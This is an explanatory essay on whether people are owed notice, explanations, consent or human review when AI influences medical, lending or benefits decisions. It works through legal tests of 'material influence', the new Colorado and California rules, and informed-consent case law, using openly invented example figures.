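# Informed Consent and the Right to Know When AI Shapes a Decision

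## What can a person be owed when AI shapes a decision about them?

Hospitals, lenders and government agencies have used computers for decades to help them make decisions about people. Increasingly, they use artificial intelligence (AI), broadly defined here as software that turns data about a person into a score, a warning, a recommendation or a piece of text. In many countries these institutions already have legal duties to tell people about the risks of an operation, the reasons for refusing a loan or the grounds for stopping a benefit. Most of those duties are older than the software, and lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether they require disclosing its use, whether they should, and whether disclosure would help the people affected.

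A woman has a chest scan, and software marks a shadow on the image before the radiologist looks at it. A lender turns down a man's application for a car loan because his computed score is below its cut-off. A state agency puts the answers from a disabled woman's yearly assessment into a formula, and the result cuts her home care from forty hours a week to thirty. Any of the three could complain that nobody told them, but that complaint leaves open what they should have been told.

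### Notice, explanation, refusal and challenge

The patient may want to know only that the hospital used software on her scan. *Notice* means telling a person that an institution has used, or will use, an AI system in a decision about them. The man who didn't get a loan probably cares more about what counted against him than about the software. An *explanation* tells a person why a decision about them came out as it did. The patient might also want her scan read without the software, which raises the issue of refusal, or *informed consent*, meaning a patient's free agreement to care after learning the facts that bear on the choice. The woman who lost ten hours of care wants them back, so she needs a way to challenge the decision. Ideally, that challenge ends in *human review*, where a person with the authority and the information to change the decision looks at it again.

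A person can have one of these without the others. In the 1970s, the Fair Credit Reporting Act required American lenders to tell rejected applicants whether a credit bureau's report had played a part in the decision, but not what in the report had counted against them. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), a file of papers on a later credit law, includes the views of Congresswoman Leonor Sullivan, who complained that many applicants then went to the bureau and found nothing adverse in their record. Those applicants had notice but no explanation. A lender can just as easily give an explanation without notice. It can tell a man that he has not been in his job long enough, which may be true, without mentioning that a computer program worked out how much his time in the job should count.

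A person can also have a right to challenge a decision but lack the information needed to use it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a law article on automation in US agencies, describes systems that cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail that could show why. The home-care claimant in that position may have a hearing date but not know whether to challenge the formula or the answers the assessor entered. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) adds that poor notice discourages some people from requesting a hearing at all.

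Refusal differs from the other things a person might be owed, partly because a person can have the power to refuse without any information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a "no" to an intervention in the body usually binds the doctor even when the patient has misunderstood the facts. But this power applies when somebody proposes to do something to you, whereas the borrower and the claimant are asking for something. If the borrower refuses to let the lender score him, he gets no loan unless the lender must offer him another route. Similarly, the encyclopedia entry notes that a patient who refuses to wait in line for an organ transplant does not gain a right to the next organ. This may be why Schwartz's early list of rights against automated government decisions, recounted in CLPR's *Technological Due Process*, includes notice, access to information,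 justification and appeal, but no right to refuse.

### Before the decision and after it

People can refuse the use of AI in a decision only if they are told beforehand, though later notice still lets them challenge the result. If the hospital tells the patient before software examines her scan, she can decline, ask for a second radiologist or go elsewhere. If it tells her a week after the reading, she can still ask for another opinion, or complain if the reading was wrong, but she can no longer refuse to have the software examine her scan.

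Early notice also lets people put things right before they are harmed. ACUS's *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), a study for the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, describes the rule for licences. An agency that plans to withdraw a licence must normally first write to the holder, set out the facts, and give them a chance to show or achieve compliance. A home-care agency that did the same would tell the claimant about the cut to thirty hours while she was still receiving forty, so she could correct a wrong answer in the assessment before losing any care.

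Early notice can include only limited information. Before the scan, the hospital knows that it will run the software but not what the software will mark or whether the radiologist will agree. An explanation has to wait for the outcome. One compromise is to tell people in advance that they can ask for an explanation later. In the 1970s, the Federal Reserve proposed that every credit application form tell applicants that, if rejected, they could ask for the reason and get it in writing.

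### Where the duties to disclose come from

Doctors' duty to inform patients is fairly recent. Ancient Hippocratic advice told physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", and for most of history patients trusted doctors to decide for them. An encyclopedia history, *Informed Consent*, dates the term to 1957 and serious discussion of it to about 1972. That year a US ruling, *Canterbury v. Spence*, tied disclosure to what a patient needs to know to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest purpose of consent is to protect research subjects from overzealous scientists and patients from confident doctors who are wrong. The Nuremberg Code, for example, was a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments. But protection does not explain why a doctor must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion. Since the 1970s most writers have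 justified consent by appealing to autonomy, a person's authority over their own life and body, although the entry finds difficulties with that too. O'Shea, a philosopher who has written a history of medical consent, adds a more practical purpose, the need to indemnify physicians.

In lending, the duty to give reasons came from civil rights law. Congress barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status in 1974. Two years later it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. US lenders must now state their reasons when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. This statement is called an *adverse action notice*, though in substance it is an explanation. The Senate committee behind the bill thought that lenders who might have to explain a refusal would be less likely to base it on prejudice (committee report, Gerald R. Ford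 Presidential Library). It also expected applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to correct mistakes. Some lenders that already gave reasons had found that applicants would then fix or complete their applications, which led to profitable loans. Knight (2024) describes much the same aims today, and finds that newer methods of judging credit fit the rules poorly.

Public administration works from the older idea of a fair hearing. Citron explains that its core elements in American law are notice and an opportunity to be heard. Notice means telling the person what the agency intends to do, whether or not a computer is involved. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, summarizes the idea as a right "to know why and to respond". The most obvious purpose is accuracy, because the person affected often knows things that the official does not. In *Osborn*, a 2013 case about prisoners who wanted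 oral parole hearings, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court agreed that fair procedure tends to produce better decisions. But he also held, as Administrative Law Matters (2013) reported, that it respects people's dignity and spares them the "sense of injustice" that comes from having no say. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* lists the rule of law as a further value in the judgment. ACUS also quotes a US appeals court's view that requiring officials to state their reasons reduces the influence of unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice.

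Consent concerns what the doctor will do to the patient, and a statement of reasons concerns the grounds of a decision, whoever or whatever worked them out. Neither arose from concern about the tools used. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, a physician's newsletter, points out that doctors have long relied on computer readings of heart traces, risk calculators and drug-interaction alerts without telling patients. The nearest precedent for AI notice is probably the credit-report rule that frustrated Sullivan's constituents, which required lenders to name a source. A right to know that an institution used AI would therefore be partly new, and anyone who claims it ought to be able to say which of the older purposes it would serve, such as giving the patient a real choice, helping the borrower find an error, or helping the claimant answer the case against her.

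### How AI gets into a decision

What a person can be owed depends a good deal on what the software produces and who acts on it. The output may be a score. Lenders were already scoring applicants by 1976, when a Senate report, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library papers, described the method. A lender took eight to twelve facts about an applicant, gave each one points based on how earlier customers with similar characteristics had behaved, and added up the points. One large retailer's figures show the appeal. About 10% of the money owed in its lowest band of scores was two to eight months overdue, compared with 2% in the highest band. Some senators objected that the method judged each applicant by other people's statistics, but most of the committee thought a carefully built score was fairer than a loan officer's impressions. Lenders can now feed far more data into far more complicated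 models, but the result is often still a number and a cut-off.

With a flag, such as the marked shadow on the chest scan, the software draws attention to something and a person decides what it means. Hospitals also flag patients, for instance those who are likely to deteriorate. A ranking has a less obvious effect. If software sorts the morning's scans so that the radiologist reads the most urgent ones first, nobody's diagnosis changes, but the patient at the bottom of the list waits longer for hers. Software can also draft text, such as replies to patients' messages or discharge instructions, which a doctor can edit or approve, with or without checking them carefully.

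A system can recommend a decision to a person or make the decision itself. Citron found both arrangements in American benefits offices by 2008. Florida's system recommended who was eligible and for how much, and a worker finalised the result; elsewhere, systems ended people's Medicaid or food stamps with no human decision in between. Much law depends on this difference, including Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In practice the difference is less clear, because a person who approves whatever the system recommends adds little to the decision. Citron describes hearing officers who tend to presume that the computer is right. Florida also cut the staff of the responsible department by 43% after it automated benefits, which is unlikely to have given workers more time to question the system's recommendations.

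At the other end, AI can have very little connection to the patient. Ashoo gives the example of a doctor who asks an AI search tool a general question about current treatments, enters nothing about the patient, and then treats her based on the answer. Some patients would say the doctor had used AI in their care. But it is not obvious that a doctor who looked up the same thing in a textbook would owe it to the patient to tell her.

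### How common it is, and how few patients know

In January and February 2026 the American Medical Association, the main professional body for doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full results are in the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed uses. The 81% also includes another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" answer, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%, and even that slightly overstates the growth because the list of uses has got longer.

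Physicians use AI mostly for reading and writing. The American Medical Association found that 39% of physicians use it to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Another use is drafting replies to patients, at 19%, while 17% use it to help with diagnosis. The headline figure therefore doesn't mean there is an 81% chance that software helped to diagnose the woman with the chest scan. But AI could also affect her care through systems that the hospital installed. Ashoo cites federal data in which 71% of hospitals reported in 2024 that they had predictive AI built into their electronic records.

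By contrast, only 16% of US adults say that a provider has ever used AI in their care, and 46% are unsure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts doctors, another hospitals and another patients. A patient whose doctor uses AI only to keep up with research may also be right to answer no. Still, different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

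Doctors do not seem eager to close this gap. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability rules came first on average. New requirements to tell patients about AI came last, just behind new consent requirements. But the question was about what would reassure doctors, so a doctor could rank disclosure last and still think it right. The 9% who were unsure pose a more basic problem, because a physician who does not know which AI tools the practice has cannot tell a patient about them.

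## When has AI materially influenced a decision?

A doctor who asks an AI search tool a general question has used AI, and so has a benefits agency whose software ends payments with no official involved. Few people would say that the two owe the same notice. A disclosure duty therefore needs a threshold, which lawyers often call *material influence*. An AI output has material influence when its effect on a decision is large enough, under a given test, to trigger a duty to disclose, but choosing that test is difficult.

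### Five possible tests

Under the broadest test, a person gets a notice if AI played any part in the decision, however small. This test is easy to apply, provided the institution knows what software it has, and it misses nobody. But it also requires a notice when a doctor used AI only for background reading or to tidy up her notes.

Under a narrower test, AI has materially influenced a decision if its output was a non-trivial factor. This excludes clerical uses but includes a credit score that a loan officer weighs alongside an applicant's payslips. Canada's directive on automated government decisions is close to this test, since it covers systems that only assist an official. Whether a factor was non-trivial is hard to check, because an officer who weighed six things can rarely say how much each one counted.

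Under the counterfactual test, AI influenced a decision if the outcome would have been different without it. This is probably closest to what most people mean by influence, but it can give odd results. Suppose a careful assessor would also have cut the home-care claimant's hours to thirty. The formula didn't change the outcome, so she gets no notice, even though no person ever thought about her case.

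Under a substantial replacement test, software has materially influenced a decision if it took over the judgment that a person would otherwise have exercised. This covers cases where an official approves whatever appears on the screen, but it misses cases where software sways someone who still exercises their own judgment.

The narrowest test is whether a decision was fully automated, and an institution can avoid it by adding an employee at the end of the process. The GDPR starts from this test, but the EU's highest court held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

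### A thousand scans

These tests of influence can give very different results. Suppose a radiologist working alone would recall 30 of 1,000 patients for further testing after a chest scan. With the software she recalls 34, and 28 patients are on both lists. The software therefore led her to recall 6 people she would have sent home and to send home 2 people she would have recalled. It was used in all 1,000 cases and changed her decision in 8 of them.

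Six of the 34 recalled patients and two of the 966 others would have had a different result without the software. Nobody can identify these eight from the hospital's records, because the radiologist read each scan only once, with the software running.

Suppose also that the software marked 60 of the scans, including those of the 6 extra patients but not those of the 2 she sent home.

| Test | Notices required | Problem |
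|---|---|---|
| Any use | 1,000 | 992 go to people whose result did not change |
| Non-trivial factor | 60 if only a mark counts; 1,000 if the absence of a mark counts too | Sending 60 misses the 2 patients sent home |
| Counterfactual | 8 | The hospital does not know whom to tell |
| Substantial replacement | 0 if the radiologist really reads each scan; 1,000 if she only approves the software's answer | The hospital has to know how she works |
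| Full automation | 0 | Misses all 8 |

The counterfactual test requires the fewest notices of any test that reaches the people affected, but the hospital can't use it as it stands. To be sure of reaching all 8 affected patients, it would have to write to all 1,000. It could reach 6 by writing only to the 34 recalled patients, but the other 2 may have the most at stake, because if the software was wrong about one of them, she has gone home with an undetected illness and has no reason to ask questions.

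The hospital could avoid this problem by having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the software's. The file would show any later change. This takes time, though, and a radiologist who knows she will see the software's reading next may read less carefully the first time.

### Colorado's law

Colorado will soon try a version of the material influence standard on a large scale. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI act, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

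It covers software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The doctor's general search is therefore outside it. It also excludes calculators, fraud-prevention tools, and tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review of administrative processing. The decision must be about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

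An output "materially influences" such a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and also affects the outcome. It can do so "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how the institution makes the decision. The definition excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It seems to combine the non-trivial factor test with something like the counterfactual test. However, the phrase about altering how the decision is made leaves the second condition unclear, because software can change how a lender makes a decision without changing the outcome.

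Under the law, the lender must give the man who wants a car loan clear and conspicuous notice before it uses the software. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough. If the lender turns him down, it has thirty days to send him a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played. It must also explain his other rights and tell him how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

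Those rights are correction and human review. He can ask how to correct personal data that is factually wrong, such as his salary, but the law does not require the lender to correct opinions, predictions or scores. He can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the result, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The law gives him no right to refuse the use of the software.

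The statute also doesn't expressly require the lender to say why it turned him down, only what it decided and what role the software had. In August, the state attorney general's office published draft rules that required an institution to give its principal reasons (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). An institution could cite "credit score and length of employment" but could not simply refer to internal policies. The draft also included model wording on the software's role, from "an automated system was the sole basis" to statements that an employee had reviewed the result.

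The woman with the chest scan gets much less. The law exempts most work by health-care providers and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. A Colorado hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", which it can include with its other notices about patients' rights. The main exception is a decision about financial help with her bill, where the hospital must describe the software's role and tell her how to request corrections and a review.

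The home-care claimant's position is less certain. The covered decisions include those about public benefits, but the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state agency might argue that it is not one.

None of the three could sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must normally give an institution sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed. That grace period does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and the provision that creates it expires in 2030. People keep their existing rights under other laws, including laws against discrimination.

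The 2024 act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, was more ambitious in most respects. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The old "substantial factor" test required only that the AI assisted a decision and was capable of altering it, according to a Mondaq article written while the new wording was still a proposal. The new law sets a higher threshold, because the AI's output must actually affect the outcome.

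### Who has to prove it

The law's assumptions matter a lot if nobody can say which decisions the software changed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed that the state would presume material influence if the software's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding (or used it to screen what they saw), and the decision was consistent with it.

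To apply the scan numbers to lending, suppose a lender refuses 34 of 1,000 applicants with the software and would have refused 30 without it, 28 of them the same people. If all 34 had low scores and the loan officer saw them, the presumption covers all 34 refusals, though the software changed only 6. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, made roughly this objection in October. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises software for being accurate. Agreement between the software and the loan officer is indeed weak evidence of influence. But the lender has the file and can ask the loan officer what happened, while the applicant has only a refusal, so it seems reasonable to make the lender produce the evidence.

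The more important issue is what counts as enough evidence, and the department proposed two standards. Under Standard 1, the law covered an output unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. A lender could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the officer had recorded a decision before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, an output could fall outside the law if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The lender would show that the officer had reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

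The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft, with the Chamber's support. But Standard 2 may excuse the lender in the cases where the software changed the decision. Those 6 applicants were probably borderline. An officer who has just seen a low score can find enough in a borderline file to justify a refusal, and sincerely believe that the refusal was based on the file alone. Recording the decision in advance, as under Standard 1, would have separated these 6 from the other 28.

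Industry also worried about indirect effects. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, gave the example of software that predicts a business will need 40 workers on a shift but doesn't choose who they are. It asked for a rule on whether such a forecast could "constrain" a decision about any one worker. On the other side, EPIC, a privacy group, pressed for stronger rules with two other organisations and testified at the hearing on 26 October.

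*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter (Staney, 2026), reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The rules keep a presumption that AI materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed its score, ranking or recommendation before or during the decision. To rebut it, an employer needs evidence about the other information the recruiter considered, the time available for the review, and the recruiter's power to overrule the software.

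In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 act in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the act's replacement. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was suspended. It is unclear whether the suspension will continue after the new law takes effect, which is still set for 1 January. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw complained that this promise is not binding.

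### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, start on the same day but use the substantial replacement test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a comparison for privacy professionals, that the rules apply only when a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output well enough to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

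If a loan officer really does all this, California's rules don't apply to the lender, even if the score changes the outcome. In Colorado, the same lender may owe the applicant an explanation. With the invented figures, California could require nothing for any of the 1,000 applicants, while Colorado would start with a presumption that covers 34 of them. California's rules also don't cover insurance, public benefits or businesses below certain sizes.

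California's rules cover fewer people but give them stronger rights. Before using the software, a business must tell them what kind of output it produces, whether that output is the sole factor in the decision, and what role the human plays. With some exceptions, it must also let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Businesses therefore have a good reason to add a human reviewer, who may or may not make much difference.

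### Why a signature does not settle it

Both states' rules depend heavily on what the human reviewer does, but reviewers are not always independent of the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. A person may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook something because the computer did not point it out. For example, Citron described in 2008 how hearing officers presume that the agency's computer is right.

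Influence is different from bias. The software may have been right about all 8 patients whose results it changed, in which case the radiologist was right to follow it. But her signature would not reveal the influence, whether the software was right or wrong. Two radiologists with the same training, authority and time might use the software differently. One studies each scan before considering the software's marks, while the other looks at the marks first and then finds reasons to agree with them. After signing 1,000 reports each, both could truthfully say that they had reviewed every image.

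How a reviewer responds when the software is wrong is more informative than how often she agrees with it. A radiologist who agrees 98% of the time may be deferring to the software, or the software may usually be right. To find out, a hospital could slip 20 scans with deliberately false marks into a training session. If a radiologist would wrongly recall 1 of those patients without the marks but recalls 8 with them, the hospital has learned a good deal about how far she relies on the software.

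It still would not know whether the software changed the result for any particular patient. But it could measure the software's overall effect by having radiologists read a sample of scans with and without it. With the numbers above, it could tell recalled patients that about one in six recalls would not have happened without the software, and tell patients who were sent home that the software changed the result for about one in 480 of them.

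## Does informed consent law require doctors to disclose AI?

Colorado's new law doesn't cover most medical care, so a patient there whose hospital never mentioned using AI would have to rely on the older law of informed consent. American judges developed that law mainly in lawsuits over surgery, and patients normally use it by suing after something has gone wrong.

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard law professor Cohen (2020) sets out what a patient must prove to win an informed consent lawsuit. The doctor must have had a duty to tell her about a particular risk and failed to, and that risk must then have come about and harmed her. She must also show causation, meaning that she, or a reasonable person in her position, would have decided differently if the doctor had told her. She still loses if an exception applies, such as an emergency.

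The duty covers only a *material fact*, one that a reasonable patient (or in some places the particular patient) would find significant in deciding. Courts in some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so the woman with the chest scan would have no informed consent claim there, even if the use of AI was material.

### What counts as material

In about half of American states, the medical profession sets the standard, and doctors must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. The Kansas Supreme Court stated this test in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960. For the chest scan, the question is whether radiologists generally tell patients about the software. In 2020 Cohen thought the technology was too new for doctors to have a custom. They probably have one now, but it seems to be not to tell patients, given how few Americans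 say that a provider has used AI in their care. A patient who wasn't told will struggle to win a claim under a standard that treats common practice as reasonable.

In the other states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon had not warned a young man that a back operation could paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to go ahead.

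This sounds better for the woman with the scan, but *Canterbury* is about facts that bear on a patient's decision to go ahead. *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a survey in which 96% of patients thought they should be told. A patient who wants to know about the software might still have the scan. Most courts limit required disclosure to the diagnosis, the risks and benefits of the treatment, the alternatives, and the option of doing nothing.

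Cohen doubts that a survey could settle the matter. The "reasonable" patient is partly a moral idea about what people ought to care about, and so differs from the average patient. Attitudes will also change as AI becomes more familiar, which depends partly on whether doctors have to disclose it.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was badly injured. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant,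 or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The second part of that test could help some patients. If the woman tells her radiologist that a computer missed her mother's cancer and she doesn't trust one with her own scan, a British court can take her concern seriously even if most people wouldn't share it. She would still have to show that the software was a risk of the scan, or that a reading without it was a reasonable alternative. In 2023 the same court held that doctors' professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable. So if a hospital's radiologists all regard the software as standard, the hospital might not have to mention the option of a reading without it.

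### A textbook, a colleague or a conflict of interest

The case law did not address undisclosed AI when Cohen wrote, so he looked for similar older cases, as a judge would. He starts with the other things a doctor may draw on when she makes a recommendation, such as a half-remembered lecture, the habits of the doctors she trained with, recent journal articles and how her last thirty patients fared. The law doesn't require her to disclose these, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If the software's mark on the scan is another such input, she need not mention it under either American standard.

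However, a doctor can usually follow the reasoning in a journal article, while often nobody can follow the software's. Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses treatments with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know that. But doctors also recommend aspirin without telling patients that doctors can't explain how it works. Unlike the doctor with the 8-Ball, they have good grounds for believing that the treatment works, and they might have the same grounds for trusting the software, such as trials or a regulator's review. On this view, a radiologist doesn't need to know how the software found the shadow if she has good evidence that it finds shadows reliably.

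Cohen then turns to cases about a surgeon's experience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient asked her surgeon how often he had done operations like hers, and he said "dozens" of times, though hers was a harder type than he had handled before. The operation left her quadriplegic, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that his inexperience was material. Since AI can help an ordinary doctor work at a specialist's level, a patient might argue that the doctor should disclose needing that help. Most courts, however, have held that only information about the procedure is material, not the doctor's qualifications. A Connecticut court did accept that a dentist's unfamiliarity with her equipment could be material, which might help a patient whose radiologist had recently started using AI software.

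Patients have had more success in court when someone other than the doctor they expected did the work. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey man said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones. Two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The court held that a patient "has the right to know who will operate". In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before having a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation, where this increased the risk of injury.

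Cohen would choose this analogy if he had to argue the patient's side. It works best where the doctor adopts the software's answer automatically, because the software has then replaced her, and less well where she weighs it alongside other factors. But both cases concern surgery, where patients have more reason to expect a particular person to do the work. Cohen thinks a patient who sees a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis might also have a claim, but he isn't sure how far that applies to software.

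The last group of cases concerns financial interests. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their professional judgement. Software might also affect a doctor's judgement, but hospitals normally adopt it to improve care, so their interests match the patient's. *Moore* would be a closer comparison if a hospital chose software that saved money but made its readings slightly worse. Even so, Cohen notes that lawsuits over insurers' incentives to limit care achieved little.

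He concludes that "the skeptics probably win the day", so that in most cases a doctor who says nothing about AI has not broken the law of informed consent. The argument for a duty is better when:

- the patient asks and the doctor misleads her;
- the software is effectively in charge;
- the software's purpose may conflict with the patient's interests;
- the doctor has no good reason to think its recommendations are sound.

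None of these applies to an ordinary reading of the chest scan, where the radiologist studies the image herself, uses well-tested software and isn't asked about it. The answer might change if the hospital required her to give written reasons whenever she disagreed with the software. If courts or legislatures wanted to extend the law, Cohen thinks they should start with doctors who are not free to disregard the AI and those who lack good evidence that it works.

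Software that works less well for certain patients is a harder case. Cohen gives the example of a breast-cancer system whose training data included too few African-American women. A doctor could still use it if it was better than the alternative, but Cohen suggests that she might have to tell those patients about the weakness. In the law review article *Race in the Machine*, Bridges argues that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. Lower accuracy for a patient's group is closer to a traditional material risk than a hospital's use of AI alone, because it makes her own result more likely to be wrong. But often neither the doctor nor the developer knows how well the system works for a particular group.

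Five years after Cohen's article, the law professor Sara Gerke gave much the same answer in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She said that there was little case law and that current doctrine did not necessarily impose a duty to disclose in most cases. She made exceptions for when a patient asks directly and when AI's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. The second exception doesn't settle much, because people disagree about what is material. Gerke also sees strong ethical arguments for disclosure, and suggests that the more AI influences treatment, the more doctors should explain. But Hatherley argues against an ethical duty to disclose in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025).

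### Rodriguez's case for a duty

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, that *Canterbury* already supports a duty to disclose AI use. The note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan showed no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez considers it material in itself that something nonhuman made or shaped the judgement, whether or not it made an error more likely.

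Cohen treats the substituted surgeon as one analogy among several, but Rodriguez sees a general principle. Courts have cared about who makes a medical judgement when one surgeon replaces another, when trainees take part, and when a hospital outsources a diagnostic reading. The outsourced reading is probably the most useful precedent for the woman with the chest scan, because it concerns diagnosis, while most of Cohen's cases concern surgery.

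Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to acknowledge AI when it "crosses from background tool to meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how the AI works, let the patient veto its use or offer a human-only alternative.

These limits would make the rule easy to follow. A hospital could probably comply by adding a sentence to every scan report, since software that checks each image is part of every reading, even when it marks nothing. But the limits also make it harder to derive the rule from *Canterbury*, which tied disclosure to a choice. If every radiologist in the hospital uses the software, the woman can only have the scan anyway, go elsewhere or do without. Rodriguez's deeper reason is that patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care. That may be a good reason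 to tell them, but it applies even to a patient who wouldn't act on the information.

### What would she have done differently?

Even if a court agreed with Rodriguez about materiality, the patient would still have to prove causation. That was fairly easy for Nadine Montgomery. The court accepted that she would have had a caesarean if she had known the risk, and that her son would then have been born unharmed. Causation is much harder to prove for a patient who didn't know about the software.

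The radiologist might send the woman home, and she might later turn out to have lung cancer. If the hospital had told her about the software, she could have refused the scan, but then nobody would have found the cancer either. Refusing would have helped her only if she had then got an unaided reading that caught what the first one missed. Her lawyer would also have to deal with evidence that the software finds more cancers than it misses, because a sensible person who knew that would probably have accepted the software's use.

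The invented figures for 1,000 scans show how rarely this would succeed. The software led the radiologist to send home two patients whom she would otherwise have recalled. If both were ill, and 5% of patients told about the software would insist on an unaided reading, then only about one patient in 10,000 would have been harmed by the software's influence and would have avoided that harm if told. That patient would still have to prove that she was the one, and the hospital's records wouldn't help her.

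Some patients in the substituted-surgeon cases avoided this problem by suing for battery, an unauthorised interference with the body. A Pennsylvania court noted in *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996) that a battery claim can succeed even if the interference was harmless. Such a claim might help a patient who had not agreed to a robot operating on her. It probably wouldn't help a patient whose scan was analysed by AI, because the software only processes an image and doesn't touch her.

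If the radiologist carelessly missed a visible tumour, the woman can sue for malpractice, whatever anyone told her about AI. An informed consent claim is most useful when the doctor read the scan competently but the patient would have chosen something else, and there may be few such cases with diagnostic software. Cohen accepts that this weakens the threat of liability. He adds that even a remote threat has often led the medical profession to write guidelines, so the law might change doctors' habits even if few patients win lawsuits.

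### Laws that require disclosure directly

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by ordering doctors to disclose, whether or not the information is material or withholding it caused harm. California did this in 2024 with *California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024), which covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about a patient's health. Each communication must include a disclaimer that AI generated it, along with instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat.

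Appointment reminders and bills are exempt, as is any communication that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) described an amendment to the pending bill that exempted written communications. The final text covers any such "communication", written or not, and doesn't specify how carefully the provider must read it. The exemption probably covers much of doctors' AI drafting, since they often approve a draft before sending it.

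This law doesn't require anyone to tell the woman with the chest scan that software marked her image. If generative AI also writes the letter with her results, she gets a disclaimer unless the radiologist reads the letter first. Under the law, patients learn when no clinician has reviewed a message, which is useful, but not whether AI influenced the diagnosis in it.

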